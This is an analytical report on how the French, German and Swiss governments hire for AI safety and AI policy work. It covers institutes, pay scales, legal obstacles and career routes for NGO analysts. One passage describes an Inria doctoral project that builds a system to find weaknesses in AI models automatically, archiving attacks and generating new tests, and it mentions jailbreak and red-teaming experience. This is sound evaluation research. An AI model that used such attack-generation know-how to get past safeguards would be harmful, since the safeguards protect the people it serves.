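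Contracts of about three years seem fairly common. The SGDSN offered one in *Chargé(e) de mission transformation numérique H/F*, an advert for a digital transformation officer at its operator of classified information systems. A three-year term may suit someone who wants experience of government without a lifelong career in it, but the recruit might return to an NGO before the ministry has benefited much from the training.

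The most specialised security jobs may be outside INESIA. The defence ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, sought an AI security expert with five to ten years' experience and a security clearance. AMIAD recruits civilian engineers, so outsiders can apply, but a junior analyst would have far too little experience.

### Pay and competition

Salaries are hard to compare because none of the four employers in the table published an amount for these posts. ANSSI set pay based on experience, Inria referred to its statutory rules, and AMIAD used the pay scale of DINUM, the state's digital directorate.

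A research post outside INESIA, at the national research centre CNRS, gives some idea of pay. *Research engineer to develop a fine-tuning pipeline for language models* (2026) offered €3,143.64 to €3,403.43 gross a month, or roughly €38,000 to €41,000 a year, on a 24-month contract for someone with one to four years' experience. CeSIA offered at least €55,000 for its head of policy analysis in May 2026, but that was a management job. A junior researcher might not lose much by moving to the state, though a senior one probably would unless the post was on a better pay scale.

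People with more conventional qualifications also compete for these jobs. When the finance ministry's inspectorate, IGF, recruited data scientists in 2025, it received 204 applications, and graduates of engineering schools clearly predominated. Of those who passed the first stage, 44% had just finished their studies, 16% had just finished a doctorate and 40% were experienced. Young applicants without government experience can therefore get through an initial selection. These results are weak evidence about policy jobs, however, because the selection panel was looking for a balance between machine learning and economic evaluation.

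### Internships and ministerial offices

Internships in France are normally for students, because the student's school must sign an agreement with the host, and they last no more than six months in a school year. An analyst who has graduated can't use one to get into a ministry. A student could do an internship at ANSSI or LNE before joining an NGO, or do one at each before looking for a permanent job. LNE's evaluation team regularly takes interns, doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and ANSSI was willing to count an internship as the first experience it wanted from its junior policy officer. When hiring people at the start of their careers, a ministry may value a few months inside the administration more than a longer period at an NGO.

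Ministers choose the small group of personal advisers in their private offices, known as *cabinets*, without a concours and often without a public advert. These advisers may be civil servants or outsiders, and their jobs end when the minister leaves. Those working on sensitive subjects may need a clearance, and pay is set for each appointment. The work can come very close to AI safety. LNE records that Clara Chappaz inaugurated INESIA when she was secretary of state for AI and digital affairs, so advisers in such an office could influence the institute without working for any of its members.

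An NGO's contacts would probably help an analyst most in getting a job in a minister's private office. An adviser who has found the analyst's briefings useful may think of them when the minister needs somebody. Political loyalty and luck matter too, and a government can fall a few months after the appointment. The analyst might therefore have a great deal of influence for a short time, then have to look for another job.

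### The €13.5 million evaluation programme

Inria's new research programme on AI evaluation could add technical posts. Inria announced the programme on 22 September 2026, and LaLIST reported on 1 October that it would assess the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. The programme is part of France 2030, the state's investment plan, and Inria runs it as a "programme agency", coordinating digital research across institutions. Le Voyer had listed such a programme among INESIA's missions when INESIA was launched, about twenty months earlier.

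LaLIST's notice does not include the number of posts, a timetable or a budget breakdown. Programmes like this usually pay for doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and engineers, so this one will probably create temporary jobs in laboratories. It could also pay for computing time or some of the work of existing Inria staff. There is no sign so far of policy posts.

One example of a job in this field is Inria's *Autotelic Exploration for Automatic Evaluation of Large Generative AI Models* (2026), a July vacancy for a doctoral student near Bordeaux. The student would help build a system that automatically searches for weaknesses in AI models. The system keeps an archive of test problems and attacks, chooses an area to explore, and uses a language model to write new tests based on examples from the archive. It then groups the failures so that people can understand them. The results might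 help public agencies working on AI safety, although Inria does not mention INESIA or the new programme in the advert.

The post pays €2,300 gross a month and requires a master's degree, strong mathematics and experience of training neural networks. Inria considered knowledge of red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model fail) an advantage, so someone who had worked on jailbreaks at CeSIA would be a good candidate, but a policy analyst would not.

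At that salary, a three-year doctorate costs €82,800 in gross pay. The real share is unknown, but if Inria spent a third of the €13.5 million on doctoral students, it could pay about 54 of them before employer's contributions, and noticeably fewer after. Even twenty doctoral students would be nearly three times CeSIA's whole team of seven, and most of them would probably come straight from university.

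### Room for outsiders

France built INESIA from existing agencies, which already had staff. LNE had specialised in AI measurement for more than 15 years, and many Inria researchers had already helped to design the evaluation programme. This approach arguably leaves less room for people from NGOs than starting a new institute would, because current employees take on the new work and each agency keeps hiring the kind of specialist it already knows. A new institute has to recruit many people quickly, and it can write the job descriptions around the risks of advanced AI.

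The agencies can also buy expertise instead of hiring it. According to La Lettre, ANSSI was under heavy demand to assess products containing AI when it sought an outside opinion on its evaluation methods. Such a contract does not create a state job for an NGO analyst.

The contract posts at the DGE, PEReN and ANSSI were open to outsiders, so neither French law nor the concours keeps NGO staff out of them. Having several separate employers may also be an advantage, since a candidate rejected by one can try another. But these posts are not evidence that there is much suitable work for NGO staff, and civil servants can also compete for posts that are "open to contract staff". It is unclear from the adverts who was hired.

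The job descriptions seem a bigger obstacle than INESIA's legal form. Of the five posts in the table, only the DGE's deputy coordinator was devoted mainly to national AI policy, and its listed tasks did not include severe risks. Technical staff have more choice because PEReN and Inria need people who can test models. A new institute might have given policy analysts more choice, but it could also have filled its posts with civil servants on secondment. Germany's institute also began with the capacity of two existing agencies.

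More money for security does not necessarily mean more AI posts either. The Sénat, the upper house of parliament, puts the SGDSN's 2026 budget at €318 million, up €23 million, and in its fuller report describes an overall 6% rise in money and staff for the wider budget area. But many of the new recruits could easily go to ANSSI's new tasks, which include carrying out the national cybersecurity strategy and preparing for two European directives on critical services and network security.

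A reorganisation of the state's digital services may create another route into government for AI safety specialists. In May 2026 the government announced a State Digital and Artificial Intelligence Authority, to exist alongside ANSSI, according to Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools*. The announcement followed a cyberattack on the agency for secure documents that affected nearly 12 million users, so the authority may focus first on the security of public services. How it will relate to INESIA is unclear. If it recruits new staff rather than transferring them from other departments, its first job adverts will show whether the state wants specialists in advanced AI risks or mainly people to run its own systems.

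## How the German federal government hires for AI safety work

Germany may eventually have an AI safety institute that employs its own staff, which France lacks. For now, DE-AISI relies on staff from two existing agencies, and the government has postponed most of the decisions that would make it an employer. An analyst at KIRA who wants to work on AI risk for the German state therefore has to start with ordinary federal jobs, most of which have little to do with advanced AI.

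### DE-AISI's first phase

The National Security Council, which is chaired by Chancellor Friedrich Merz and includes ministers and the heads of security bodies, decided to create DE-AISI, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The digital and interior ministries then set it up together. The institute is virtual in this first phase, so the people involved presumably stay on the payrolls of BSI and BNetzA. A spokesperson for the digital ministry reportedly confirmed in early August that this core group was already at work, several weeks before the formal launch.

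DE-AISI's mandate is scientific and technical. Invest in Berlin repeats a description of it as a "think and do tank", and BSI has said that DE-AISI will not regulate or supervise markets.

It is less clear which subjects the institute will cover, and this will determine which specialists it needs. Pralle and colleagues, in an analysis published by the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, read the Council's decision as mainly about cybersecurity. That would fit the public debate Wählisch recalls from the time, about whether attackers could use Claude Mythos, a model made by the US company Anthropic, against German banks and other financial firms. The ministry has since announced a second phase, in which the institute would have more capacity and cover more subjects, including the opportunities of advanced AI. It would also pass security findings on to companies and civil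 society. An institute focused on cyberattacks would mostly hire security engineers, while the broader version would also need people who can explain results to non-specialists.

The government has said little about how it will get from the first phase to the second. In July 2026 it told parliament that it could not yet give details of the long-term legal structure. Three months later it still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding, according to the Bundestag news item *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (27 October 2026).

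Building the core from existing agencies creates few openings for outsiders, because the agencies can reassign their own staff. BSI had handled this kind of work before the Council's decision and had specialists available. *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben* (Kühn 2025) describes a BSI site on the campus of Saarland University with about 30 staff and two AI units. One unit works on the security of AI, and the other works on assessing AI systems and on technical support for consumer protection. We don't know how many of these staff now work for DE-AISI, but they are obvious candidates for BSI to reassign.

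Outsiders might still benefit indirectly if BSI replaces the staff it moves, but it is unclear whether it has the money to do so. The Bundesregierung's *Cybersicherheit und Stellenabbau im Bereich IT-Sicherheit im Geschäftsbereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2025) reprints questions in which members of the opposition party AfD cited reports that the interior ministry and its agencies, including BSI, had lost about 344 IT security posts. BSI's job adverts, however, describe a growing workforce, with one giving a figure of about 1,700 and two others about 1,800. Both could be true if many of the deleted posts were vacant.

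No vacancy in DE-AISI's own name has been found since August 2026. This is only weak evidence that nobody is hiring, because BSI or BNetzA would probably advertise posts in DE-AISI's core under their own names, and general web searches miss many adverts on government job portals.

### Ordinary entry into federal service

German federal agencies usually advertise each AI safety post separately and choose among the applicants. There is no single equivalent of the French concours for these jobs. The constitution requires agencies to choose by aptitude, qualifications and professional achievement, so a minister can't simply give someone a permanent post because their briefings were good.

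Federal staff are either civil servants (*Beamte*), whom the state normally appoints for life, or public employees, who have contracts under a collective agreement, the TVöD. Someone who joins from an NGO in mid-career is more likely to become a public employee. Both systems grade posts by the education the work requires. A bachelor's degree generally leads to the upper intermediate grades and a master's degree to the higher service, which includes most policy desk officers in ministries.

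The grades in BSI's adverts follow this pattern. *IT-Security Engineer im Digitalen Verbraucherschutz (w/m/d)*, an advert for a permanent technical post, offers TVöD grades E 13 to E 14, the master's level, or the equivalent civil service grade. For a post on the physical security of computing infrastructure, BSI asked for a bachelor's degree in a field such as electrical engineering or computer science, and also accepted an advanced vocational qualification.

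The subject of a degree may be a bigger obstacle for NGO staff than its level. A political scientist with three years of work on the risks of advanced AI would probably fail the first check for the infrastructure post, however good their published work, while an engineer who had never thought about those risks would pass.

Security vetting comes next and can take months. BSI signs the contract only after a positive result, apparently from this vetting. It advises students who want to start work straight after university to apply at least six months ahead. They can apply before they graduate but need the degree before they start. BSI welcomes applicants of all nationalities, although the vetting may require them to have lived in Germany for a certain time. This could also affect Germans who have spent several years abroad, which is common in AI safety because many of the field's employers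 are in Britain and the United States.

The wait to be hired is harder for someone whose grant is about to run out than for someone with a secure job. However, several of the more relevant federal posts are temporary, which is less of a sacrifice for NGO staff than for an engineer with a permanent job in industry. For example, an interior ministry agency near Munich that develops tools for the security authorities advertised a job turning legal rules into requirements for AI systems. The contract would run until 30 July 2028, according to a copy of the advert on the jobs site Jobijoba.

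### Offices of members of the Bundestag

Members of the Bundestag choose their own assistants and pay them from a parliamentary allowance, so this route avoids most of the formal steps. A member can hire someone after one conversation. The contract ends no later than the member's mandate, and an assistant who wants a ministry job afterwards has to apply for it like anyone else.

Work as a parliamentary assistant suits NGO analysts fairly well. Assistants prepare committee meetings, draft speeches and write questions to the government. These questions can matter a good deal for AI policy. For example, the government said in a written answer to parliament in October that it had no long-term plans for DE-AISI. Assistants also learn how ministries reply to awkward questions, which outsiders seldom see.

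Parliamentary groups also employ policy advisers, who may specialise more than an assistant who covers all of one member's subjects. We found no KIRA employee who moved into either kind of job. The only link we found is a KIRA lobbyist who had previously worked for a member of the Bundestag.

### What two candidates would earn

In federal jobs that require a master's degree, a policy analyst with a master's in political science and three years at a Berlin think tank would normally start in grade E 13, as would a machine learning researcher with a master's in computer science and three years at a technology company.

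Within a grade, pay rises in steps. Someone without relevant experience starts on step 1, and someone with at least three years usually starts on step 3. Experience is relevant if the earlier work was close to the new job, which leaves the agency some room for judgement. The researcher would have a strong case if the new job involved testing models. The analyst would have to persuade the personnel department that writing papers for an NGO was much the same as writing them for a ministry. If that failed, the agency could still choose to credit some of the years as useful experience.

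On the federal pay table in force since May 2026, grade E 13 pays very roughly €4,900 a month before tax at step 1 and €5,500 to €5,800 at step 3. If the agency recognises all their experience, both candidates would be at step 3 and earn about €66,000 to €70,000 a year, plus an annual bonus. A grade E 14 post would pay perhaps €400 a month more. Agencies can also pay supplements to IT specialists who are hard to find, so the researcher might earn slightly more than the other candidate.

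| | Policy analyst | Machine learning researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Likely grade | E 13 | E 13 |
| Step if the agency counts all three years | 3 | 3 |
| Approximate annual pay on step 3, without bonus | €66,000–70,000 | €66,000–70,000, possibly plus a supplement |
| Approximate annual pay on step 1, without bonus | €59,000 | €59,000 |

This is good pay for the analyst, well above the roughly €50,000 per full-time equivalent that KIRA's lobbying budget would have allowed in 2025. KIRA's salaries are not public and may be higher if other budgets cover part of them, but the analyst would probably earn more after the move even on step 1. On step 3, they would earn about as much as CeSIA offered its head of policy analysis in May 2026, and they would not have to manage anyone.

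The researcher compares the same salary with what AI companies pay. Pralle and colleagues cite an industry report by the payroll platform Rise, which found that pay for AI safety and alignment specialists has risen by 45% since 2023. This figure is not a survey of the German market, and it does not show the level from which pay started. But federal pay has certainly risen much more slowly, and the best researchers can choose among employers in several countries. The federal scale gives both candidates nearly the same salary, but only the researcher has a strong financial reason to refuse it.

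### The ban on paying more

DE-AISI's advocates therefore want to free it from the scale. There are two obstacles, and removing one is not enough.

A federal authority such as BSI has to apply the collective agreement, which leaves little room to negotiate. If DE-AISI were a company under private law, the agreement would not bind it in the same way. Advocates usually suggest a GmbH, a limited liability company, with the federal government as its only shareholder.

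The second obstacle is the Besserstellungsverbot, or ban on better treatment, which prevents bodies that depend on federal funding from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. Without it, the government could avoid its own pay rules by moving an office into a company and funding the company. Under the ban, the new GmbH would face roughly the same pay ceiling that the change of legal form had removed. DE-AISI would need an exemption to match a company's offer of €110,000 to the machine learning researcher.

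SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, is the usual model for such an exemption. It is a GmbH, wholly owned by the federal government, that funds risky innovation projects. Section 5 of the SPRIND Act, which parliament passed in 2023, lets the company itself decide on exceptions to the Besserstellungsverbot where compelling reasons require them. The reasoning was that an employer in a highly competitive field has to negotiate quickly and make offers it can keep. Under a similar rule, the head of DE-AISI could make the researcher a binding offer while the rival offer was still open, without first asking a ministry for permission.

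KIRA proposed this model early. In March 2025 Fox and Leicht argued that a German institute should be neither a traditional public authority nor part of a university, because it would need to react quickly and recruit leading people on competitive terms. They cited SPRIND as proof that a state body can work somewhat like a start-up. KIRA's *AI Security Institute* (2025) calls for an independent scientific institute without regulatory powers, and KIRA still listed the project in the lobby register in June 2026.

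The digital industry association Bitkom, which has more than 2,300 member companies, reached a similar conclusion. In its 2026 position paper *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)*, Bitkom asks for a cabinet decision to found the GmbH and a law that exempts it from the Besserstellungsverbot. The same law would eventually give the institute access to classified information. Bitkom wants the digital ministry to take the lead so that DE-AISI does not have to get several departments to agree to every decision.

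Pralle and colleagues also point out that federal money normally comes in annual tranches, while AI research priorities can change within months or even weeks. Section 3(2) of the SPRIND Act lets SPRIND manage 30% of its yearly federal allocation itself, so it can carry that money into the next year and move it between approved purposes. The same share of a €60 million budget would give DE-AISI €18 million to use flexibly. They also expect the government to keep enough control, because as sole shareholder it would appoint the director, could issue instructions and would have full rights to information.

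The British example supports higher pay more clearly than it supports setting up a company. The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, yet it pays better than the rest of the civil service. Germany would need to copy the freedom to set salaries, and a GmbH is only one way to get it. Pralle and colleagues concede that the advantages of a GmbH depend on the law that parliament passes for the institute as well as on its legal form. They leave open whether a public body could have similar freedoms. Passing a law also takes time. BSI could also lose its evaluators to an institute that pays better and works on the same models.

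Pay may not be decisive either. Bitkom expects the institute's mission, speed and technical quality to attract top people more than salaries do, although it still wants the option of paying above the scale. An exemption from the pay rules would not provide a well-known technical director, and Bitkom reports that the founding team's reputation drew other researchers to the British institute in its first months. It also says the prime minister helped recruit some of the first researchers himself.

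A policy analyst would gain little from the exemption, because an employer would struggle to claim compelling reasons for paying above the scale when many qualified people would accept E 13. The analyst might benefit more from faster hiring, which Bitkom also wants.

### The size of the institute

The proposals for DE-AISI's budget start from the British institute's, but they use different estimates of it.

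| Source | Annual budget | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fox and Leicht | About €60 million | What they expected Britain to spend in the coming years |
| Bitkom | At least €50 million on average for two years, then at least €75 million | British budget, which Bitkom converts to over €76 million |
| UK AI Security Institute, according to Pralle and colleagues | £66 million | Actual annual funding |

The €60 million and €75 million figures are both for an institute about the size of Britain's, so the gap between them is not really a disagreement about how large DE-AISI should be. The German government has adopted neither figure.

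Bitkom says the British institute has more than 250 staff, up from the more than 100 that Fox and Leicht reported in March 2025. Its budget is therefore about €300,000 per employee, which covers equipment and research as well as salaries. At the same ratio, a German institute could employ about 200 people on €60 million or about 250 on €75 million. The British institute has priority access to state computing power, so a German institute that had to buy its own might employ fewer.

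An institute of 200 to 250 people would change the job market for NGO staff even if it hired few of them. If one post in ten went to a policy generalist, there would be 20 to 25 such jobs, about ten times KIRA's registered lobbying staff in 2025. KIRA could supply at most a small share of the recruits, and most would have to come from ministries, universities and other think tanks.

### Technical evaluators and policy generalists

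Policy posts could easily make up less than a tenth of the total. When the decision became public in June, Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger said that the institute should bring together "top expertise", according to dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026). Bitkom considers the technical level of the staff the decisive factor and would release the money in stages, as the institute hires leading technical people. Under that plan, DE-AISI would look for a technical director first, then a founding team of researchers, and policy analysts later.

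KIRA's staff mostly do policy work, as do those of Pour Demain, which planned to set up its own German legal entity. They can explain what a test result means for a government, but few of them could build the test. For them, the tasks in each proposal matter more than the budget. Fox and Leicht gave the institute three tasks: spotting new trends in AI and their political consequences, advising the government on AI and national security, and technical research into threats. The first two are close to what KIRA already does. This may reflect what Fox and Leicht know best, but it is also a reasonable view of what a government needs when it has test results and nobody to interpret them.

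Bitkom's paper emphasises engineers, but it also includes such work. It calls for regular situation reports on advanced AI for the digital, interior and defence ministries, the Chancellery and the National Security Council. Someone has to turn the evaluators' findings into a few pages that a minister can use, and answer questions when a new model changes the assessment. This looks like the DE-AISI job that best suits an NGO analyst. It would probably involve classified material, so the analyst would need a clearance and have to get used to writing for readers who cannot discuss the text in public.

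International cooperation is another possible area of work. DE-AISI already exchanges information with its counterparts in France and Britain and with the EU's AI Office, and it is supposed to help develop common standards. BSI has hired for similar tasks in cybersecurity. Its *Cybersecurity Specialist ENISA Liaison* (ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency) is a temporary post in Bonn for an experienced candidate, who coordinates international activities and develops strategy for BSI's role in European bodies. A KIRA employee who had followed the negotiations on the EU's Code of Practice would know this type of work but might know too little about cybersecurity.

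The planned exchange with companies and civil society could create a third group of posts. NGO staff know many of the people the government would be talking to. But the government has not said who would run the exchange, and an existing press or outreach department could take it on.

The AI Act may create more generalist work than DE-AISI does, because enforcing it takes a lot of coordination. The financial regulator BaFin and the state media authorities remain responsible for AI in their own sectors. BNetzA coordinates them and supervises products that no authority covered before, and the states can also transfer their supervision of AI systems to it (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Staff have to decide which authority handles a case and make sure that a bank and a broadcaster get compatible answers. Lawyers are the most obvious candidates for this work. An NGO analyst who knows the Act well could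 compete with them, but the job would mostly concern ordinary products and rarely the severe risks that brought the analyst into the field.

Regulatory posts at BSI are similar. *Speaker in the Cybersecurity Department for Civil Aviation* is the English title of one BSI advert, but the post is almost certainly for a desk officer, since the German word *Referent* can mean either. The recruit would analyse security rules for aviation, help companies follow them and develop information services that use AI. The post is permanent and based in Freital, near Dresden. An analyst could do much of this work after some training, but would make little use of their knowledge of AI risk.

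Some of the most suitable jobs are outside government. *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI-Based Technology Forecasting, Foresight & Trustworthy AI Policy (m/f/d)* advertises a post funded by the federal research ministry at CISPA, an information security research centre in Saarland. The researcher would run two rounds of forecasting with European experts, publish a report on each and connect the research with work on the AI Act and technical standards. This is close to the trend-spotting that Fox and Leicht want from DE-AISI, but it is a postdoctoral job, which excludes most NGO analysts. Anyone who took it would advise the state from outside, so the hire would not count as a move into government.

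In all these cases, an NGO analyst can offer the ability both to read a technical evaluation critically and to explain to a minister why it matters. Ministries already employ many lawyers and political scientists, and BSI has engineers, but fewer people have both skills. How useful this combination is to DE-AISI will depend on the second phase. As long as the institute borrows its staff, BSI and BNetzA can provide both the testers and the officials who write up the results. Pralle and colleagues would restrict the institute's cooperation with the two agencies to general findings, to keep it separate from enforcement. If the government follows that advice, DE-AISI will need its own staff, including some to write the reports.

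## How the Swiss federal administration hires for AI policy work

Switzerland has no AI safety institute, so an analyst at Pour Demain who wants to work on AI for the federal government has to apply to an ordinary office. Four offices, each in a different part of the administration, handle most AI policy, and none of them deals mainly with severe risks.

### The four offices

The Federal Office of Justice is behind schedule with its bill on the Council of Europe's AI convention, and the government now plans to open the public consultation in spring 2027, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026). The bill's general rules would cover only matters that affect fundamental rights, and the government wants to make other changes sector by sector where it can. This work requires lawyers who know how Swiss statutes fit together. Someone who has spent three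 years studying dangerous AI capabilities would have little to add without a law degree.

The Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM), based in Biel, prepares the non-binding measures, such as guidelines, industry standards and voluntary commitments. In October 2026 it published a toolbox for associations and companies that want to write their own AI codes. Albert Rösti, the minister whose department includes OFCOM, had chaired a discussion of non-binding measures in February, according to the Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026).

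OFCOM is probably the best match for Pour Demain's policy staff. Its staff have to read foreign codes, talk to companies and turn the results into a text that an industry will accept, and Pour Demain did something similar when it commented on the EU's Code of Practice. The subject would be different, however, because the European code has a chapter on the safety of the most advanced models, while a Swiss code might help a trade association decide how its members should label chatbots.

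The Directorate of International Law, part of the foreign affairs department (EDA), deals with international AI rules and coordinates with the other two offices on putting them into Swiss law. It presumably looks for international lawyers first. The Federal Chancellery, which supports the government as a whole, is responsible for the administration's own use of AI.

Other federal bodies do smaller parts of the work. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery, the data protection commissioner checks compliance with the Data Protection Act, and the intellectual property institute assesses what AI means for copyright and patents. Sector-by-sector regulation will probably spread the work further. OFCOM's toolbox appeared with a report on existing and planned measures in each sector, based on a survey of all federal offices. If the health office needs new rules for diagnostic software, it will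 most likely give the task to someone who knows medical devices.

The number of federal employees who work on AI policy is not public. The division of tasks suggests that each office has a few generalist posts, some only partly about AI. For a specialist, the lack of colleagues may matter as much as the lack of vacancies. Nobody in these four offices seems to be employed to judge a model's test results, so a recruit who could do this would have no team to join and no obvious post to be promoted to.

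### A coordination office instead of an institute

The federal universities ETH Zurich and EPFL founded the Swiss National AI Institute in 2024 with CHF 20 million from their governing board, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide. The institute has been training a Swiss language model with partners and, despite its name, is not an AI safety institute. No government decision to create or plan a state body for testing advanced models has been found.

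Andrey (2026), in *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, suggests giving the task to the National Test Institute for Cybersecurity (NTC). Andrey is a Green member of the National Council, the lower house of parliament. He wants the NTC to become an independent testing body whose findings are recognised internationally, and compares it to the Spiez Laboratory, which examines chemical and biological hazards for the federal government. This would create technical posts like those DE-AISI may one day offer, but would do less for policy analysts. So far, the proposal is one politician's idea, published in a newspaper column.

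The proposed coordination office got further. In September 2025 the government listed the possible expansion of a federal AI coordination office among its priorities for 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Council announced priorities for 2026*. The result appears to have been a stronger version of the administration's existing competence network for AI. The government moved the network's contact point from the Federal Statistical Office to the Chancellery on 1 February 2026. When it announced the move in the Swiss Federal Council's *Bund plant gezielte Massnahmen für den Einsatz von KI in der Bundesverwaltung* (2025), the government acknowledged that some units would need extra staff but left the decision on funding until the following spring.

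By September 2026 the administration had only CHF 2 million to carry out its AI strategy and had cut the planned measures from eight to six, Swiss IT Magazine reported. Better coordination was one of the original eight. It is unclear whether it was kept in full, or whether the Chancellery got any of the additional posts.

Even a well-staffed contact point would be an odd place for an AI risk specialist. Its staff answer questions about the use of AI in the administration, refer difficult ones to experts, keep a database of projects and write factsheets, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Competence Network for Artificial Intelligence*. The State Secretariat for Security Policy and the National Cyber Security Centre both support the network, so a recruit would meet people who work on national security, but they would discuss matters such as whether an official may paste a confidential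 document into a chatbot.

In March 2026 the administration was also looking for outside suppliers of data and AI services worth CHF 57 million. Such contracts often run for several years, so the sum is hard to compare with the CHF 2 million for the strategy, but contractors seem likely to do much of the new technical work.

### Ways into the administration

Switzerland has no equivalent of the French concours for ordinary federal jobs. It abolished lifelong civil servant status for almost all federal staff in the early 2000s, and employees now have contracts under public law. Offices must advertise most vacancies publicly; exceptions include short temporary jobs and internal moves. Each office chooses its own staff, which ought to suit NGO applicants, because a head of section who has read an applicant's work can give it as much weight as a diploma.

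It is hard to tell whether that happens on AI. No advert from 2025 or 2026 for an AI policy post in the four offices has been found, though there may well have been some, since adverts usually disappear from the federal jobs portal after the deadline. The likely requirements described above are therefore inferred from each office's tasks.

Internships work differently from those in France. The Swiss administration offers them to graduates as well as students, generally for up to a year, but graduates must normally have finished their degree within the past year. A political scientist could therefore leave university, spend a year at OFCOM and then apply for a permanent job there with good references. After two years at Pour Demain, the same person would normally no longer qualify for the internship. The rule favours people who work for the state before joining an NGO, so internships are a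 poor route for NGO staff into the administration.

The EDA recruits its diplomats through a separate competition, which requires Swiss citizenship and a university degree. Diplomats change posts every few years, so a former NGO analyst who passed might work on AI in Geneva and then on trade in Nairobi. The EDA also hires lawyers and other specialists for its head office through ordinary job adverts, which are a more direct route to a job on AI rules.

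Most federal jobs are open to foreigners, but the government can reserve posts for Swiss citizens where the work involves sovereign powers, which can be the case in the police, the army or diplomacy. Employees who handle sensitive information must pass a security check, and how thorough it is depends on the post. An OFCOM official who drafts voluntary codes might need only a light check, or none. A job at the State Secretariat for Security Policy, where knowledge of AI-assisted attacks would be most useful, would require a more thorough one.

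### A part-time parliament

Analysts in Bern have barely any opportunity to become full-time assistants to a member of parliament, as they can in Germany's Bundestag. Members of the Swiss parliament officially serve part-time, and most have another occupation. They meet for four regular sessions a year of about three weeks each. Each member receives about CHF 33,000 a year for staff and office costs, which would pay perhaps a third of one junior salary. Parties and parliamentary committees have some staff, but they cover many subjects.

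Members therefore get much of their expertise from outside, and the law makes this easy. Each member can obtain access passes for two people, whose names and functions are listed in a public register, according to the Swiss Parliament's *Register der Zutrittsberechtigten* (2025). With 246 members, that allows up to 492 passes. Pass holders can enter the parts of the building closed to the public, where members are easiest to reach between votes.

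*Eine Regelung für transparentes Lobbying im eidgenössischen Parlament* (2018), by the Staatspolitische Kommission des Ständerates, explains that interest groups get these passes by asking a member of parliament for one. The Kommission, an upper-house committee, had drafted a reform in response to a call for formal accreditation of lobbyists. According to Année Politique Suisse, a chronicle of Swiss politics, the committee then decided by its president's casting vote to recommend dropping the reform, because a bare majority found the draft too complex. Unlike KIRA's entry in the German Lobbyregister, the pass register contains neither staff numbers nor budgets.

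It could still settle whether anyone at Pour Demain holds a pass, and from which member. Neither is known. Neither the contacts with parliament that Pour Demain advertises nor its 2022 workshop shows a lasting tie to a particular politician.

Members of the Swiss Parliament who share an interest can also form a parliamentary group, which is open to all parties and listed in the *Registre des intergroupes parlementaires de l’Assemblée fédérale*. Almost 30 members founded one on AI in autumn 2026. Its backers are the software company Salesforce and SwissAI, an association of AI users, according to Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026). The group plans to hold two events a year during parliamentary sessions and to visit companies and institutions. It wants to hear from experts in society, business and science. Pour Demain could speak at one of these events, but the group's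 backers are paying for it and will probably have more say over whom it invites.

In October 2026, National Council members from every parliamentary group nonetheless took up Pour Demain's subject, calling for global AI risks to be central to the summit that Switzerland will host in 2027, according to Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*. Andrey writes that the government now recommends accepting a cross-party motion on the summit, which also asks for the necessary resources. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reports that the government shares some of the concerns of the Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 colleagues but opposes their motion for a binding treaty on severe AI risks.

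The Swiss parliament needs the expertise of AI risk NGOs but offers very few jobs. Members with so little staff may well have had outside help with texts this specialised, though there is no public evidence that it came from Pour Demain. If it did, the analyst who helped would have had real influence without changing employer, and the member would have had neither the money nor much reason to hire them.

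### The Geneva AI summit

Switzerland will host the fifth international AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and half of the programme covers safe and responsible use, according to OFCOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The summit creates more extra AI policy work for the administration at once than any other current project, so it is the most likely source of temporary posts.

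The department for environment, transport, energy and communications (UVEK), Rösti's department, leads the preparations for the 2027 Geneva AI summit with the EDA and the economics department. OFCOM manages the project, and its staff and the EDA's run the individual strands of work. In August 2026 the government put Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, in charge of overall coordination, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Her appointment shows that the government is willing to bring in an outsider for the summit, but her career is very different from an NGO analyst's.

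Below that level, the plan was to manage with existing staff. The internal papers released as UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026) warn that the summit would tie up considerable staff time, which the departments would have to make up internally. The team was to keep growing until the event, but the government had ruled out additional general federal funding, so each person working on the summit would have to be moved from another task or paid from an existing budget.

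OFCOM could still use fixed-term contracts, for example by moving an experienced official to the summit and hiring somebody for a year to do that official's normal work. No such post is known to have been advertised, and the budget would not cover many. In August 2026 the government estimated that the main event would cost about CHF 6 million. If it spent CHF 1 million of that on temporary staff at CHF 150,000 a year each, including social contributions, it could pay six or seven people for one year.

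By the time of their second paper, UVEK and EDA had pledges of CHF 2.5 million towards the costs from cantons, companies, foundations, civil society bodies and universities. The government says that sponsors will have no influence on the official agenda, so a foundation that supports AI safety work could not expect its sponsorship to get the subject onto the programme.

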